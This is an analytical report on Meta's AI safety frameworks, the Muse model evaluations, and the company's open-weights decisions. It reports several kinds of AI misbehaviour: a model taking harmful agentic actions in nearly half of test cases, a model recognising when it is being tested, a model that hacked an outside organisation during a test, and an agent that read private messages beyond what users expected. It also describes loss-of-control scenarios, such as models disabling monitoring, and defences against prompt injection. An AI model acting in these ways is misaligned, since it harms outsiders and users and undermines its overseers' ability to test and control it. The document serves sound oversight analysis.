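Meta was in effect measuring marginal risk. This makes sense when attackers can already download an equally useful model, but much less sense when the existing model is closed. Meta's definition did not distinguish between the two cases.

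The high-risk level reduced the problem because a model reached it by giving significant help, even if the help was not unique. Mowshowitz noticed that this standard was far stricter than the rest of the document implied, and wondered which one Meta would apply. He considered the stricter one reasonable if Meta meant it.

The Center also objected to the requirement for *all* the enabling capabilities, arguing that a model that helped with only one important step would escape some of the safeguards. Under Meta's framework, a model could also be high risk if it greatly improved performance on key tasks, so the Center's argument was not quite accurate. But a model that lacked one capability could fall short in the first round of tests, and Meta might then never measure how much it helped with the others.

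### What Meta left out

The Center's first complaint was that Meta considered only misuse. Every scenario involved a person who wanted to do harm, though experts expected 2025 to be a year of AI agents that act by themselves. Mowshowitz made a similar point by comparing Meta with Google DeepMind, which updated its framework in the same week to cover AI that deceives its developers. Meta mentioned deception only as something that could make test results unreliable.

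Mowshowitz was most concerned about automated AI research, in which AI systems improve AI with little human help. Meta mentioned it as a capability that might make a model more useful to an attacker, but did not include it in the list of outcomes. A model that could build its own successor would therefore have raised concern only if it made a cyberattack or a biological attack more likely. Mowshowitz thought Meta's method made such omissions likely, because it counted a danger only if Meta could trace a direct route from the model to a specific disaster. He also wanted the list to include nuclear and radiological weapons and AI that manipulates people.

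Meta had defended this approach as a way to focus on the most urgent dangers rather than "theoretical risks". Testing whether a model can exploit a software flaw is easier than testing whether it might escape human control. But a company that waits to prepare for a danger until it can simulate it may not be ready in time.

### How firmly Meta was bound

Mowshowitz was right that the framework's coverage of governance was thin, though he was wrong that it had no section on the subject. It had one called "Governance & transparency". Meta wrote that a leadership team and senior decision-makers would make decisions, but it didn't name their positions, so outsiders could not tell who would be responsible for a bad release. Mowshowitz also found no procedure that would make it hard for Meta to loosen its rules later.

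One of Mowshowitz's readers criticized Meta's promise to protect critical models from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". The reader thought this condition meant Meta was merely promising to do what was in its interest. The technical limit is hard to avoid because no company can promise perfect security, but the commercial limit is harder to excuse, since Meta could decline to build a model it could not afford to protect. Oddly, Meta's promise to protect high-risk models from theft had no such condition.

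Stein-Perlman objected that Meta gave no details of its risk assessments. He thought the safeguards were unpromising, as far as Meta described them, and that the cyber outcomes were very hard to reach. He also doubted that Meta would ever have to stop development. A model was critical only if Meta could not mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could avoid that classification by proposing a narrower deployment or adding safeguards so heavy that the model was barely useful. He noted that OpenAI's policy had a similar weakness.

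### How the framework compared with its rivals

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI published a more systematic assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They compared twelve companies' frameworks with the way industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. The criteria covered how a company identifies and analyses risks, what it does about them, and who is in charge.

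Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with Meta in between. The median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

Some of the findings confirm what the critics had said about Meta. Only four companies scored anything for having a senior executive dedicated to risk, and Meta was not one of them. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The researchers also warned that companies could lower their standards together if they measure their risk against competitors' models, and Meta's uplift studies were open to this problem.

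Stelling and colleagues scored whether a company had made a commitment, not how good the commitment was or whether the company kept it. They also accepted that low scores may be natural in a young industry. They assessed Meta's first framework, and four months later Meta changed several of the things they had measured.

### The second framework and loss of control

The largest addition to Meta's 2026 framework covers loss of control, a kind of danger Meta had earlier left out. Meta approached this subject differently from the others. It examined how people's current means of controlling AI systems might fail, rather than trying to list the disasters that might follow, because many of them are hard to foresee. In a footnote, Meta assumes that if an AI system stopped performing as intended in such a situation, catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

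Meta concentrates on two failures. The first is that its staff can no longer tell whether a model is safe before releasing it. This could happen if AI research sped up so much that new abilities appeared faster than people could test for them, or if a model behaved well in tests and differently afterwards. The second is that Meta can no longer monitor a model in use, because the model disables the monitoring software or learns to look obedient while doing something else.

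Testing has two stages. In the first, a model reaches a checkpoint if it can consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, selectively change its test performance when testers try to elicit this, or pursue a second, conflicting task without doing the main one noticeably worse. A model that reaches any checkpoint goes on to more realistic tests, such as whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer who improves AI at Meta.

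Meta also tries to define a substantial acceleration in AI progress. Models would have to master new benchmarks within six months of their publication in several fields, such as mathematics and scientific knowledge. This would have to happen with at least two of the latest benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Outsiders can check this criterion, which is rare in documents of this kind.

Meta has not yet set thresholds for two familiar risks. One is that people come to depend on AI so much that they gradually lose the ability to supervise it. The other is that a model escapes containment, for example by copying its own weights to another computer. Meta says both are worth investigating but too poorly understood to measure. It says the same about risks from nuclear and radiological weapons and from AI that controls machines such as drones.

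### Numbers in place of adjectives

Stein-Perlman had asked for detail on risk assessment, and the second framework gives much more. For hacking, Meta begins with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. If a model scores at least 75% in any category with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta provisionally rates it high risk and blocks the deployment until harder tests are finished.

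This threshold is easy to reach. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches 75% when *p* is only about 13%. To stay rated high after the harder tests, a model has to do something much harder, such as taking over a company-sized network without setting off standard alarms.

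The limits for biology are looser. For example, Meta would require a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the dangerous questions in a test called BioTIER. This minimum falls to 40% when testers use standard tricks to get around the model's safeguards, so a model could give unsafe answers to 60% of the questions and still meet it. Meta says it may demand more of a more dangerous model.

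The second framework also applies to more models. The first framework's glossary defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the most advanced models, although its introduction also included models that matched them. Under the glossary's definition, a company that trailed its rivals could have decided that none of its models counted. Meta now includes models that are likely to be more capable than its own earlier ones in a dangerous field, and any model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Mowshowitz had noted that Meta, unlike other companies, did not use amounts of computation to trigger tests.

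### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

One change looks like a retreat. In the table of risk levels, Meta replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models, and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk ones. The promise to stop was one of the few things Mowshowitz had praised.

The conditions for continuing development changed less than the labels did. Under the first framework, Meta only had to identify adequate mitigations before resuming work on a critical model. Under the second, it may continue only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate. That is stricter, and in practice Meta would still have to pause while it built and tested the safeguards. But the table of risk levels more vaguely allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta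 no longer says plainly that it will pause. A manager under pressure to ship a product would find it easier to read the new wording as permission to continue.

The second framework also widens the definition of critical risk. A model is now critical if continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a threat scenario, even if Meta never releases it. The table no longer includes the step in which Meta looked for further obstacles and could downgrade a model if it found one. Mowshowitz had objected to that step because an obstacle present at the time of an open release may disappear later, when nobody can withdraw the model.

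Meta says in its list of changes that it replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to" as the main standard for both high and critical risk. This overstates the change for high risk, since a model already reached that level by giving significant help. The change matters most for critical risk, though a model can still reach that level under the "uniquely enable" standard as well.

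### Which criticisms Meta met

| Criticism of the first framework | The second framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only misuse (Center for AI Policy) | Adds loss of control | Met |
| Leaves automated AI research off the list of outcomes (Mowshowitz) | Makes it a threat scenario with its own tests | Met |
| Looks for all the enabling capabilities at once (Center for AI Policy) | One strong category of hacking skill, or one loss-of-control checkpoint, triggers further tests | Met |
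| Gives no detail on risk assessment (Stein-Perlman) | Gives test methods and example limits, and promises public reports | Met |
| Counts a threat only if the model "uniquely" enables it (Mowshowitz, Center for AI Policy) | Uses "substantially contribute" as the main test, but keeps "uniquely" for part of the critical level | Partly met |
| Lets existing AI models excuse a new one (Mowshowitz, Stein-Perlman) | Assesses "net new" harm against a world without general-purpose AI, but still allows existing models in the comparison group of uplift studies | Partly met |
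| Does not say who is responsible (Mowshowitz) | Names the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, and protects whistleblowers | Partly met |
| Has no procedure for loosening the rules (Mowshowitz) | Requires a yearly review and a published list of changes, which the same two officers confirm | Partly met |
| Sets the cyber outcomes too high (Stein-Perlman) | The target needs only typical security, but the attack must cause mass casualties or significant financial loss | Partly met |
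| Lets Meta avoid stopping by narrowing the planned deployment (Stein-Perlman) | Keeps that clause, but adds a route to critical risk that does not depend on deployment | Partly met |
| Assumes that attackers will have only today's tools (Mowshowitz) | Adds fine-tuning to tests for open releases, but still considers only current tools | Partly met |
| Omits nuclear and radiological weapons and manipulation (Mowshowitz) | Lists the weapons for further study, and still has no separate category for manipulation | Partly met |
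| Limits security to what is "commercially practicable" (Mowshowitz's reader) | Keeps the same words for critical models | Unmet |
| Relies on Meta to police itself (Center for AI Policy) | Uses outside experts where Meta considers it appropriate | Unmet |

Meta did more to address complaints about what it covered and how it tested than complaints that it had left itself too much freedom. The change to "net new" is more important than it looks, because a danger in Meta's model can now count as new even if a rival's model already poses it. However, the definition of an uplift study still includes existing AI models among the resources available to the comparison group. In the invented example, Meta's staff would have to ignore the rival's model under one passage but could count it under another.

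The two named officers are an improvement over an anonymous leadership team, but neither is independent of the lab that builds the models. Meta also published a list of changes without explaining why it made them, although it says in the same document that it will justify its updates.

The last criticism came from the Center for AI Policy, which wanted the government to require independent safety tests because no American law at the time obliged Meta to keep its promises.

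### What the Muse reports found

Meta promised to publish a "preparedness report" whenever it released a new frontier model, covering the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. It published three in about the first three months. This table shows how Meta rated each model before it applied safeguards.

| Model | Date of report | Chemical and biological | Cybersecurity | Loss of control |
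|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | 28 April 2026 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark Contemplating | 3 June 2026 | High | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 9 July 2026 | High | High not ruled out | Moderate or lower |

Meta concluded that its safeguards brought all three models down to "moderate or lower" in every field, and released them.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* attributes the high rating for biology to results well above those of human experts on laboratory troubleshooting and to evidence of skills that could help an attacker directly. Meta said it could not rule out a substantial contribution to a weapon. It added refusals and systems to detect persistent misuse, and the finished product refused or safely answered 98% of the BioTIER questions, far above the 80% minimum. The framework worked as it should here,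 because Meta acknowledged the danger and added protection before release.

The rating for hacking also had some outside support. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the challenges in Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, on the first attempt. But Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that the model could not complete a full attack that required combining many steps.

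The results on loss of control are more worrying. Meta's framework gives an example limit of 50% on a test called Agentic Misalignment, which measures how often a model takes harmful actions when it works as an agent. Muse Spark scored 47.7%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. Meta published the limit and the result within weeks of each other, so it may well have known the score when it chose the limit. Even if it didn't, a limit that allows harmful actions almost half the time offers little protection. Meta pointed out that Muse Spark did not yet act as an agent in its apps.

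Another difficulty was that Muse Spark often detected that it was being tested. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found the highest rate of this awareness it had seen in any model. The model's outputs raised the possibility of a test in 19.8% of cases on public benchmarks, compared with 2% on Meta's internal ones. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness had affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or influenced the decision to release. Meta also admitted, with the kind of candour critics had asked of companies, that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible even if it was not, and that tests of behaviour alone could not rule this out.

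By July the score on Agentic Misalignment had fallen to 1.1%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026). The model had also become harder to trick into breaking its rules. Much of this is probably real progress, but the new model also scored 55.1% on a test of situational awareness, up from 29.3%. A model that understands its circumstances better may be better at recognising a test, which could explain part of the improvement.

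Muse Spark 1.1 was much better at hacking than its predecessor, scoring 92.9% on the Cybench hacking test. Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity, and added safeguards for outside developers, who could now use the model through an API. In another test, which used long, realistic attacks, the model still succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, compared with 26% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

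Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) is less thorough. Muse Spark Contemplating uses several copies of Muse Spark to reason about a problem for longer. Meta ran only some of the tests, and assumed that the model's hacking skills matched those of Muse Spark because users could reach it only through a chat window. Meta also thought that it might pose similar risks for new kinds of biological weapon, but put off a full assessment until a later deployment required one. This is the most destructive biological outcome in the framework, and its scenario involves experts who could learn a great deal from a chat window.

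Meta has been slower to deliver on another promise, a public "model spec" describing how its models should behave, including that they should accept being shut down and not seek power by coercion. The April report measured Muse Spark against an internal specification. Outsiders need the published text to judge whether the standard is right and whether the model met it.

### A test that reached the real world

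On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another organisation during a test of its hacking skills. Capacity's *Three labs, one containment failure* (2026) says this happened because Irregular, the outside company testing the model, had misconfigured the system and accidentally given the model internet access. The model then found and exploited a flaw in the other organisation's security.

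Blunt Rochester (2026), a US senator, wrote to Zuckerberg that the incident raised basic questions about how Meta contains its models and who authorises tests with weaker safeguards. Her second question concerns a tension in the framework. Meta usually tests models before adding safeguards, because testers learn little about a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. These tests require excellent containment, but containment is one of the areas where Meta has set no threshold.

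The incident shows that a model can do harm outside Meta without reaching any of those thresholds, and before Meta has decided whether to release it. It does not show that the rating for loss of control was wrong, because someone had left the model a way out, and the scenarios Meta measures concern models that deceive their testers or evade monitoring.

Under its framework, Meta must promptly update a model's report after a major incident if the incident materially changes its earlier assessment. The same rule applies when a model moves from closed to open release, as Muse Spark Open did in October 2026. The reports on Muse Spark and Muse Spark Contemplating are not enough for the open release, because both left out malicious fine-tuning on the grounds that users did not have the weights. Muse Wonder also needs a report. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for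 AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta described some safeguards for agents when it launched the model, but a preparedness report must also give the test results and explain why Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable.

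## What changed at Meta, and who or what caused it?

Meta changed course on open weights twice in about fifteen months. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it released, and in April 2026 it kept its new leading model closed. By October 2026 it was publishing the weights of a large model again, though not its best one. In the same period Meta rewrote its safety framework, hired security researchers and postponed its Muse agent. Competition explains both changes on open weights better than criticism does. A promise to governments and a California law best explain the two safety frameworks. The safety community deserves some credit for the frameworks, because its members had proposed much of what the governments asked for.

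The table grades the evidence for four possible causes. "Strong" means that a law, a promise or Meta's own account links the cause to the change, and the details match. "Moderate" means that Meta had a clear motive and some detail supports the link, but another cause could also explain the change. "Weak" means that the evidence is little more than suggestive timing or general plausibility. A dash means that there is no evidence for the cause, or that there is evidence against it.

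| Change | Competition | New leadership | Governments | Safety critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First safety framework (February 2025) | Weak | – | Strong | Moderate, through governments |
| "Careful" letter (July 2025) | Moderate | Moderate | – | Weak |
| Muse Spark released closed (April 2026) | Moderate | Moderate | – | Weak |
| Second safety framework (April 2026) | Weak | Weak | Strong | Moderate, mostly through laws |
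| Security researchers hired (June 2026) | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Board to approve safety criteria (August 2026) | – | – | Weak | Weak |
| Open weights resumed (August to October 2026) | Strong | – | Weak | – |
| Muse postponed (April to September 2026) | Moderate | – | Weak | Weak |

### Why Zuckerberg became careful

In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that giving its models away would do Meta little harm. The company did not sell access to AI, so releasing Llama did not reduce its revenue, as Nolan recalled a year later. Zuckerberg also expected rivals to stay so closely matched that "open sourcing any given model isn't giving away a massive advantage", as quoted in Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*.

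Events in 2025 weakened both arguments. The Llama 4 models came out in April and disappointed many developers. According to *Life After Llama*, critics alleged that Meta had trained them on the answers to benchmark tests, which Meta denied. In June the company made its deal with Scale AI and began offering researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. If those researchers found a way to catch up, publishing it would give rivals something Meta had paid a great deal for.

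In the letter Meta published on 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg gave a different reason. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. Safety researchers had warned about self-improving AI for years. Zuckerberg's letter went further than Meta's framework at the time, which treated self-improving AI only as something that might help an attacker.

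Zuckerberg had already expressed this reservation in 2024, when, as Nolan notes, he said on a podcast that it might not be safe to release a model after a significant change in AI capabilities. By 2025 he had come to believe that such a change was close. His letter named no model or threshold, so it committed Meta to nothing. Critics may have helped form the reservation originally, but there is no evidence that they prompted him to repeat it that July.

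The new leadership probably had more to do with it. About two weeks before the letter, The New York Times reported that Wang and other senior members of his lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, and building a closed model instead. Meta had intended to release Behemoth openly, and it replied that its position on open source had not changed. The report is the closest thing to an inside account of the decision, but it describes only a discussion. It also doesn't separate the effect of new leadership from that of competition, because Zuckerberg had brought in Wang to repair a commercial failure.

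Governments probably didn't cause the change. A week before the letter, the Trump administration published an AI plan that encouraged companies to release open weights.

### Muse Spark stays closed

Meta introduced Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and did not publish its weights. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) called this a pivot from the company's earlier strategy and reported that Meta's shares jumped 6%. Investors may have been responding to the model itself rather than to the decision to withhold its weights, since it was the first product of Zuckerberg's expensive reorganisation.

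The Next Web (2026) suggested a commercial reason for the change, that open release gives away technical advances while a company is trying to close a gap with its rivals. Meta's position fits this explanation. Ars Technica described Muse Spark as the company's most credible model yet, after a year in which Wang faced early research difficulties and doubts about his experience. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already kept their best models closed, so Meta was adopting the normal practice of the companies it wanted to catch.

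Safety was also a good reason, under Meta's own framework, not to release Muse Spark's weights, because without safeguards the model was high risk for chemical and biological weapons.

When Meta kept Muse Spark closed, it said it hoped to release future versions openly. That hope would be odd if danger had been the main reason for keeping the model closed, because future versions would be more capable, though Meta could have expected to develop better safeguards for open models in the meantime. A simpler explanation is that Meta wanted to keep its newest work to itself for a while, and that the safety case also supported doing so.

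### Open weights again, with conditions

The closed period lasted four months. On 10 August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of small open models, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that Meta expected to release the weights within a few weeks.

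In August, Meta promised to give away its best model. The release took nine weeks. By the time Meta published the weights on 15 October, as Muse Spark Open, it had introduced Muse Wonder, and it acknowledged that the open model was less capable, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). Meta may have needed the extra weeks for safety training, or it may have preferred to wait until it had something better to sell. Public information doesn't establish which.

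In the essay he published with Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg cited competition with China as a reason for the return to openness. He wrote that American open models should be the best in the world and that restricting access to foreign ones would not achieve this. Nolan adds two motives that Zuckerberg did not mention. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and the company wanted to reassure investors that it could still compete. An open model can also win developers and political allies even when it is not the most capable.

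Government policy may have made openness slightly more attractive. In the first week of August, officials told AI companies that the administration's planned voluntary safety tests would not apply to open-weight models, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). The exemption favors a kind of release that cannot be undone. Meta announced its return to open weights days later, but the timing is probably a coincidence. Zuckerberg had already written a newspaper article on the same themes in July, and Meta would have needed more than a week to write a 6,500-word essay and prepare a family of models.

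Muse Spark Open also tests the theory that Meta had closed its models for safety. Meta had rated two earlier versions, Muse Spark and Muse Spark 1.1, high risk for biology before safeguards, but the April rating did not keep the weights private for long. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meta gave the open model extra safety training and said it met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Either the extra training was robust enough to hold up on computers Meta doesn't control, or Meta had found the remaining risk acceptable for some other reason, such as the strength of the open models already available.

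Muse Wonder, which remains closed, fits a safety explanation a little better. Pogorelec reports that Meta could not rule out a high risk of chemical and biological misuse if the model had no safeguards. Forlini (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that an independent tester ranked the model first on cybersecurity tasks. But Forlini also reports that Meta will use the new models in future versions of the Muse assistant, for which it charges up to $100 a month. Zuckerberg's 2024 argument that Meta could give AI away because it didn't sell it no longer holds.

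### Why Meta postponed Muse

Muse is a personal agent that reads its user's email, books appointments and makes purchases. Meta moved its launch from April to September 2026. Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September that the company had spent the delay on safety and security.

*How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) gives the fullest account of that work. Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta Superintelligence Labs, writes that the team had been using Muse since early 2026. It was the first time they had given a program access to their inboxes and calendars and let it run unattended, and this "didn't always work out as planned". He says most of the effort on the project went into making the agent safer.

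The main danger he describes is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them. No training reliably prevents this, so Meta's engineers assumed that an attacker might take over the agent and tried to limit the damage. Each user's Muse runs on its own virtual computer. The agent works inside a sealed part of that computer and never receives the user's real passwords. Everything it sends outside passes through a separate program, Sentinel, which it cannot override. Other models, outside the sealed part, check its requests and answers for signs of an attack or catastrophic risk. Meta also offered outsiders up to $300,000 for reporting a flaw, including up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects a single user.

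This is expensive and specific engineering, which makes Zuckerberg's account credible. His reasons were largely commercial. In the same post he wrote that people won't use an agent that doesn't do what they ask, and that trust would soon distinguish one company's agents from another's. The best explanation, which the table has no column for, is therefore that Meta's employees used Muse and found that it made mistakes with their own data, and the company decided that the public would not accept this.

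Safety critics had little visible part in the delay. Most of the work protects the user's own accounts, while the critics worried mainly about weapons and loss of control. The hacking incidents of July and August 2026 might have lengthened the delay, but they cannot have started it, because it began in April. Competition usually pushes a company to launch early, but Meta had room to wait because OpenAI unveiled its rival product, Dots, only after Muse had reached the top of the app charts.

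### What employees reported after the launch

The delay did not prevent some alarming failures. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done without being asked. One man who used it for fishing forecasts received a message giving his balances at two banks, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him someone else's details. Others heard about a childcare request they had not made and orders they had not placed.

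Meta's spokesman called these isolated incidents. He said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Paul could not establish whether the balances were real. If the model made them up, it exposed nobody's private information, but an agent that makes up bank balances can't be trusted with payments.

A second complaint is better documented. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had not connected the two. Staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, helped Paul reproduce this. On an Android phone, Muse read the message from on-screen notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and tools meant for people with disabilities. In both cases it bypassed the menu where users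 choose which apps to connect, and relied on permissions they granted during setup.

The spokesman was right that Muse used only permissions people had given it. But those permissions allowed more than a user would expect. Sheasha's precautions do little about that, because they are designed mainly for an agent under attack, and nobody was attacking Muse.

More than 10 million people had downloaded Muse by then, and about a quarter of those who had set up accounts were using it every day. The posts come from an employee group for reporting faults, so they cannot show how common the failures were, but they do show that the reporting channel worked. About the delay, they suggest that Meta did real work on security but launched a product that still surprised its own staff.

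### The hiring of Virtue AI's founders

In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, the co-founders of Virtue AI, along with others from their team. The start-up made tools that attack a company's AI systems to find weaknesses, and tools that block harmful behaviour while the systems run. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* quotes an internal memo saying that safety was "foundational" for a company that was shipping AI to billions of people and building more capable agents.

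The reporting lines support the memo. Li and Song went to work for Nat Friedman, who runs products, and Koyejo joined FAIR. Meta was then preparing to release Muse, so it needed people who knew how to secure an agent. According to Axios, other labs were also investing heavily in agent security.

Axios also connects the hiring with government pressure. Anthropic had just withdrawn its latest models, and AI companies were wondering which models the White House might pull next, and why. That gave them an extra reason to hire security experts. But the memo as quoted does not mention the government, and hiring three founders and their team normally takes longer than the few days between Anthropic's withdrawal and the hiring, so the timing is weak evidence that government pressure led to it.

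One of the recruits, Song, had publicly shared the safety community's concerns. In 2024 she co-wrote an article with Bengio and Hinton in the journal Science about extreme risks from AI. Her appointment put someone who takes those concerns seriously inside the organisation that builds the models. It doesn't show that Meta had accepted them, since she is also a leading specialist in computer security.

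### The test that reached another company

Meta also admitted in early August 2026 that Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another organisation during a test. The model entered the organisation's internal systems and altered them, according to a report in The Information cited by Claims Journal.

Irregular, the contractor that had mistakenly left the model online, said this was the same fault in its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. It said the incident involved no sandbox escape or sophisticated attack. In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the agent had found an unknown flaw and used it to reach the internet. The shared fault also helps explain the timing of Meta's disclosure, because Irregular's other clients had good reason to search their own records once Anthropic had described the problem.

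The incident counts against any claim that Meta had simply become safer, and it gave critics a concrete example. In The Philadelphia Inquirer, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute asked how anyone who had seen these break-ins could expect to control something far more capable. His question is fair, though failing to disconnect a test computer doesn't mean a company has lost control of its models in general, and learning to disconnect one may teach it nothing about controlling a superintelligence.

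Meta promised to investigate and publish a report, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). Five days after the disclosure, Zuckerberg proposed in his essay that independent directors approve the criteria for releasing models. 腾讯科技's Chinese commentary *扎克伯格发长文定义Meta的AI路线图* (2026) interprets this as an answer to people who doubted that so much power over AI should be concentrated at Meta. If so, it would be one of the few cases in which Zuckerberg gave up some authority in response to a complaint. But neither the essay's timing nor the commentary shows whose complaint he was answering. In the same essay he criticised his competitors for concentrating power, so he needed some reply to the obvious question about his own power.

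### Zuckerberg refuses a joint slowdown

None of these changes brought Zuckerberg closer to the critics on the pace of development. In his August essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he expressed surprise that people who build AI talk about it with so much "doom". He argued that safety rests on a balance of power. In his view, if many people have capable AI, none of them can dominate, whereas restricting it for safety would create the concentration of power that people should fear.

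In September, when others in the industry were calling for labs to slow down together, he replied that each should go at the pace it needs to train its models safely. He argued that labs will do this without an agreement because customers reject agents that don't do what they ask and labs are liable for the harm their models cause. He added that any lab can hire independent evaluators, as Meta does in some areas, and can devote most of its computing power to serving customers instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. He wrote that Meta had committed to the latter.

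The argument about customers holds for faults that customers notice and dislike, but not for a customer who wants help making a weapon, because an agent that helps him is doing what he asks. It also doesn't cover harm to outsiders, such as the company that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into.

Liability could give outsiders only limited protection. Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, as Paul points out, so the company is trying to reduce the liability that Zuckerberg cites as a safeguard. And no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company could pay. Zuckerberg's commitment on computing power may be more valuable, since it concerns the danger he mentioned in 2025. However, he described it only as a "significant majority" and did not say how anyone outside Meta could check it.

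Zuckerberg repeated his refusal in an interview with the Financial Times in October, when Meta introduced Muse Wonder and he said the company had reached the frontier. Forlini compares a slowdown to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, because every lab would fear being overtaken by one that stayed out. This overstates the case a little, since a weaker lab would still need time to pass the strongest ones if they slowed down. But the closer Meta gets to the front, the less time it would need, and the more Zuckerberg's refusal matters. He also had strong commercial reasons to refuse. Meta planned to spend $145 billion in 2026, mostly on computing, and needed products to justify the spending.

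### What governments asked of Meta

Governments had been making demands of Meta since the first Llama leak, and the company's response depended heavily on whether it had to comply.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, asking how Meta had assessed the risks of LLaMA before releasing it. They could embarrass him but had no AI law to enforce. Six weeks later Meta released Llama 2 to a much wider public, but it published far more about the new model's safety, including tests in which more than 350 people tried to make it produce unsafe responses. The letter might have encouraged this, but Meta was also now offering a chatbot for commercial use, and its customers would have wanted the same information.

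On 21 July 2023, three days after the release of Llama 2, Meta and six other companies made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test models before release, with some help from outsiders, to report publicly on what the models could do, and to protect unreleased weights from theft. Because the last promise covered only unreleased weights, Meta could still choose to publish its weights, which was what the safety critics most wanted to prevent.

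The promises Meta made at the international summit in Seoul in May 2024 had more effect. Meta and 15 other companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, due in Paris in February 2025. Each company was to set thresholds for severe risks, and not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Meta published its first framework on 3 February, a week before the Paris meeting, and Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published theirs within about a week of Meta's. The companies are unlikely to have published so close together without the deadline, which makes this the clearest case in the record of an outside demand changing what Meta did.

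Meta resisted proposals that would have bound it by law. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. The state could have sued developers that didn't comply. Meta argued that a developer cannot be responsible for what other people do with an open model, and that the bill would discourage open releases. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, after opposition from much of the industry.

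In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice to help companies comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Meta's proposal for board oversight came eight days after that power took effect, but the timing is the only link between them.

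Meta also tried to influence who would write the next laws. In August 2025 it announced a political committee to support candidates for state office in California who favoured lighter AI regulation, and in September it created another for the rest of the country. According to press reports, it planned to spend tens of millions of dollars. Spending that much to prevent state laws suggests that Meta expected to have to follow them.

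### How the critics' ideas reached Meta

In September 2025, while Meta was setting up those committees, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any important change. They must also publish an assessment when they release a new frontier model, and must protect employees who report dangers. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Meta called it a positive step after it passed.

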